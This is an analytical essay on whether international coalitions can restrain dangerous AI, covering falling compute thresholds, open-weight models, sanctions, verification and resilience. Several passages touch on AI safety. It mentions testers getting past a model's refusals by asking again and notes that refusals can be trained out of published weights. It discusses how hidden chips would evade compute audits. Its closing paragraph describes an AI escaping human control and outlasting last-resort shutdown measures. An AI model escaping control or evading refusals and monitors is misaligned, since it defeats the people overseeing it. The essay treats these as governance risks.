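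Hidden projects might also progress more slowly because they would have to be small. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), much of the measured progress in algorithms may come from training runs getting larger, because some improvements save more compute in large runs than in small ones. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, a modern design needed about 6 times less compute than an older one in a tiny run, but 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. These experiments were far smaller than any commercial training run, so the pattern may not hold in larger runs.

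### When a training run slips below monitoring

Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10²⁴ operations today, and a coalition monitors only runs above 10²², the size below which MIRI's draft treaty requires no permission. The coalition would no longer monitor the training once better methods cut the required compute a hundredfold. If the required compute falls by a factor of r each year, this takes log(100) / log(r) years.

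| Annual fall in compute | Research unrestricted | Research at half speed | Research at a tenth of the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 8.4 years | 42 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 5.1 years | 26 years |
| 10 times | 2.0 years | 4.0 years | 20 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 2.2 years | 11 years |

Once the run needs only 10²² operations, a single H100 can do it in about four months. The coalition would then have to worry about anyone who could afford one chip, not just governments and large companies.

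The calculation assumes that progress continues at a constant rate, that it helps small runs as much as large ones, and that the coalition never lowers its limit. It also assumes that everyone knows the best methods, which isn't true today. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. Closing a gap that large would take another 3.7 years if the compute required falls 3-fold each year, or about one year if it falls 60-fold. Companies that keep their methods secret therefore give a coalition more time.

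Other techniques would shorten the time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that letting a trained model reason for longer can make it more dangerous without more training. Adapting an existing model to a new purpose typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train it.

The figures in the table also depend on how many operations a dangerous model is assumed to take. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the most capable of their time. If a dangerous model took 10²⁶, every figure in the table would double.

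Limits on research could make more difference than any of this. Even at 60 times a year, slowing research to a tenth of its speed gives the coalition 11 years, more than it would get from the lowest estimate without any limits. But limits on computing wouldn't slow research that much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cataloged 36 innovations behind two well-known models and found that developers could have made half of them with no more than eight H100s, though that half may not account for half of the gains. A coalition would therefore also need something like the research ban in MIRI's draft, which would require the cooperation of every country where capable researchers live, including countries with few chips.

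A coalition could also base its limit on what a model can do instead of on compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, in the proposal Kaplan was responding to, suggested that companies pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Such a limit wouldn't weaken as training got cheaper. But loss doesn't reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, and inspectors can't measure loss in a project they haven't found.

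### Open-weight models and the hardware to run them

An outsider doesn't have to train its own model if it can download one almost as good as the best closed models. How far downloadable models trail the closed ones depends on the test. Recent measurements appear in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the British government's AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks.

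| Measurement | Date | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, Raschka | December 2026 | 3 months (6 for the best American open model) |
| General capability, Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Public benchmarks | May 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks | May 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| Hacking skills, AISI | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
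| Hacking skills, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Open models' lag is longer on private benchmarks, perhaps because developers can't tune their models to questions they haven't seen. Raschka notes that companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released. The shortest figures therefore probably understate the lag somewhat, but even a ten-month lag leaves little time to negotiate a treaty.

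Safety training does little to protect a published model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks in one evaluation. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused, but AISI got around the refusals by asking again. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, found, however, that GLM-5.2 blocks some sensitive biology questions, though fewer than American models do. Anyone with a model's parameters can train such refusals away.

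Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. The leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has roughly 3 trillion parameters, according to its developer's site. At four bits each, these take up 1.5 terabytes, which would barely fit in the memory of eleven Nvidia H200 chips. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so this cluster would be small enough to escape monitoring under MIRI's draft. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that even models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less. *Small models, big threats* (2026) warns that rules aimed at large training runs miss models of this size.

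Before a model is released, a coalition has to restrain only a few companies, most of them in the United States and China, but once the model has been released or stolen, it would have to restrain everyone with a dozen chips. A few governments can still control the largest training runs because chips are concentrated, but that control does little after a dangerous model has spread.

### Which losses a late coalition could reverse

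In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to undo.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | Tricks that defeat chip monitoring |
| Limits on training | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI or longer reasoning | Training across many small clusters; failed limits on research | |
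| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate by itself | | |
| Political support | | Society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change | AI companies' influence; states refusing inspection; weak enforcement |

The five losses that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse all involve knowledge or software, which people can copy. Governments can change their minds about inspections or rebuild a threat of sanctions, but they can't erase knowledge of an algorithm. A coalition that forms late therefore can't fully make up for the delay by being larger or stricter.

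The losses also make one another worse. Untracked chips are more dangerous when developers can spread a training run over many small clusters, or when better algorithms let them use fewer chips. Governments could add to the problem by stockpiling chips before a ban or refusing to let anyone count the chips in military data centers.

Barnett recommends several steps governments could take now without committing to a halt. They could require new chips to report their location and to stop working when the chips can't do so. They could steer small buyers toward renting computers in large data centers instead of owning chips. They could keep chipmaking machines out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspections. Barnett thinks governments should act early because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and a warning may never come.

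These ratings are one researcher's judgments, and a few could be too pessimistic. For example, limits on research could still keep some of the best methods from spreading if those methods stay inside a few companies. But the rating for released models is hard to dispute, since thousands of people may have copies within a day.

### Trade leverage after AGI

Most of the coalitions described so far rely on trade, so their threats would weaken if AGI let an outsider make what it now buys abroad. Countries import many goods because foreign workers make them more cheaply or know how to make them better. An economy in which machines did most of the work would have less reason to import them. It would still need minerals, energy and chips, and intelligence alone can't create deposits of minerals such as gallium.

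Faster growth would also make some penalties easier to bear. Suppose sanctions cause a one-time loss of 5% of an outsider's output. An economy that grows by 3% a year makes up the loss in about 21 months, and one that grows by 30% does so in a little over two months. But if the coalition withholds something the economy needs to grow, and growth falls from 30% to 20% a year, output after five years is a third lower than it would have been.

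Embargoes on consumer goods would therefore lose much of their force, while control of chips, materials and energy could matter more. This would strengthen the case for choosing members by the chokepoints they control rather than by GDP and population, as the middle-power agreement does. This is speculative, because nobody has seen an economy like this. In the early years an outsider might depend on foreign chips more than ever, so a coalition would have the most leverage before the outsider could make its own chips.

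The outsider would probably also gain more from going ahead. If AGI doubled what a state could win and halved what sanctions could take away, the coalition would need four times its former strength to deter that state by sanctions alone.

### Rival blocs and the outsiders they shelter

Outsiders have more potential partners in a multipolar world. China accounted for almost 35% of Russia's foreign trade in March 2025, up from less than 20% in 2021, according to GIS Reports' *The coevolution of sanctions and a multipolar world order*. Between February 2022 and January 2025, the United States imposed 976 secondary sanctions on those in other countries who helped Russia, including 283 in China, 125 in the United Arab Emirates and 118 in Turkey.

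Smaller states have found inventive ways to avoid such pressure. Vietnam paid for Russian weapons with its profits from a joint oil venture in Siberia, so no dollars changed hands. The Emirates tightened their checks on banks and traders but kept trading with sanctioned countries. GIS Reports expects sanctions to speed up the shift to a multipolar world by pushing their targets to build their own payment systems and supply chains.

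Each additional bloc gives an outsider another possible protector. If each rival bloc independently has a 20% chance of sheltering an outsider, the outsider's chance of finding shelter rises from 20% with one rival bloc to 59% with four. Sheltering an AI project may also be easier than sheltering a nuclear one, because a friendly government could rent the project computers or send it a model without shipping equipment across a border.

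A bloc might help an outsider that shares its enemies, as China helped Pakistan with its nuclear weapons program, but it would have little reason to if it thought any superintelligence could escape control. The superpowers enforced nuclear restraint together partly because each had found its own allies difficult once they had the bomb. Rival blocs might cooperate over AI for a similar reason, but probably only after their leaders came to see an ally's project as a danger to themselves.

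If the blocs that can supply advanced chips or models don't cooperate, a coalition has to include the leading state of each one. Today that means mainly the United States and China. If there were five such blocs, a single refusal could undo the work of the other four, however many smaller countries had joined them.

### Using AI to detect violations

Better AI could make some violations easier to find. In the earlier example, only about 15% of intelligence agencies' alarms about superintelligence projects were correct, because the agencies falsely flagged 5% of harmless projects. If AI analysts cut that rate to 0.5%, about 65% of the alarms would be correct. A coalition could then act on its alarms with much less risk of attacking a harmless data center.

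AI companies could also log all the work their chips do, so that auditors can check how much of it goes into making AI more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), who propose this in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, admit that the basic version wouldn't withstand determined cheating, but they think additional measures could keep the error at around 6%.

This may be enough to verify a slowdown, but not a ban. Suppose a company has the equivalent of a million H100s and can hide 6% of them. Those 60,000 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in less than five hours. An auditor could still tell whether the company had cut its research by two thirds. But to enforce a ban on single training runs of that size, the coalition would have to know what nearly every chip was doing.

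Barnett suggests hardware that checks whether a chip is running an approved model, along with satellite images, records of power use and paper trails. The hardware is still mostly at the prototype stage, and governments would have to secure it against attacks by other governments. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust, so a demanding system isn't politically hopeless.

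AI could make other violations harder to find. Today, a secret project needs some of the few people who can advance the technology, and other governments might notice if those people disappeared from public view. A project whose researchers were mostly AI systems would need far fewer recruits. Interviews with scientists, which MIRI's draft relies on to enforce its research ban, would then reveal much less. The coalition would have to inspect the work of the AI systems themselves, possibly using other AI systems whose reports both sides trusted.

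AI would probably help more with verifying members who agree to open their data centers than with finding outsiders who don't. A member can let an inspector's software read its logs, but an outsider would reveal only what it couldn't hide, even with good AI to help it.

### The case for resilience

If denial is going to fail, governments might do better to prepare. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren 2026) describes a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Uren takes it to mean that the agencies no longer think it possible to keep AI's hacking abilities out of the wrong hands, and that organizations therefore have to be ready for them.

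Resilience avoids most of the problems that coalitions face. A hospital that secures its computers protects itself first, so it has less reason to free-ride. No outsider has to agree, and no member has to punish anyone. If attacks become less effective, the technology is also less useful to a state that wants to attack others, which lowers G in the participation condition.

Defenders also get a head start when the best models are closed. AISI treats the lag of 4 to 7 months as time in which defenders can use those models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything comparable. If fixing the most important systems takes a year and the lag is six months, those systems are exposed for the other six. A coalition that delayed the release of dangerous models by six months would close that gap, even though the models would still spread eventually. This aim is much more modest than a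 permanent ban and would need the cooperation of only a few companies and their governments.

Speed can also favor attackers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes, so attackers could see where the flaws were. Companies can send out updates faster, but many hospitals and small firms are slow to install them.

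Some dangers may have no adequate defense. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that certain capabilities do most of their harm once a model crosses a fixed threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through key steps toward a biological weapon. Developers with small budgets may eventually reach that threshold, however far ahead the leaders are by then. Defenders with better AI can keep repairing software, but they can't quickly make everyone immune to a new pathogen.

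Suppose 1,000 groups can make a dangerous virus, and each has a 0.1% chance of releasing it in a given year. The chance of at least one release is then 63% a year. A defense that contains nine outbreaks in ten lowers the chance of an uncontained outbreak to about 10% a year, but that still adds up to 63% over ten years. If only ten groups can make the virus, the same defense keeps the ten-year risk to about 1%. For a danger like this, keeping the technology from most groups and defending against its use work much better together than either does alone.

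An AI that escaped human control would be harder still to defend against. Barnett cites a RAND study of last resorts, which include setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere and trying to shut down the global internet. Even these might fail, partly because some data centers are shielded against such pulses. To guard against an escaped AI, a coalition would have to prevent the training run in every country able to carry one out.
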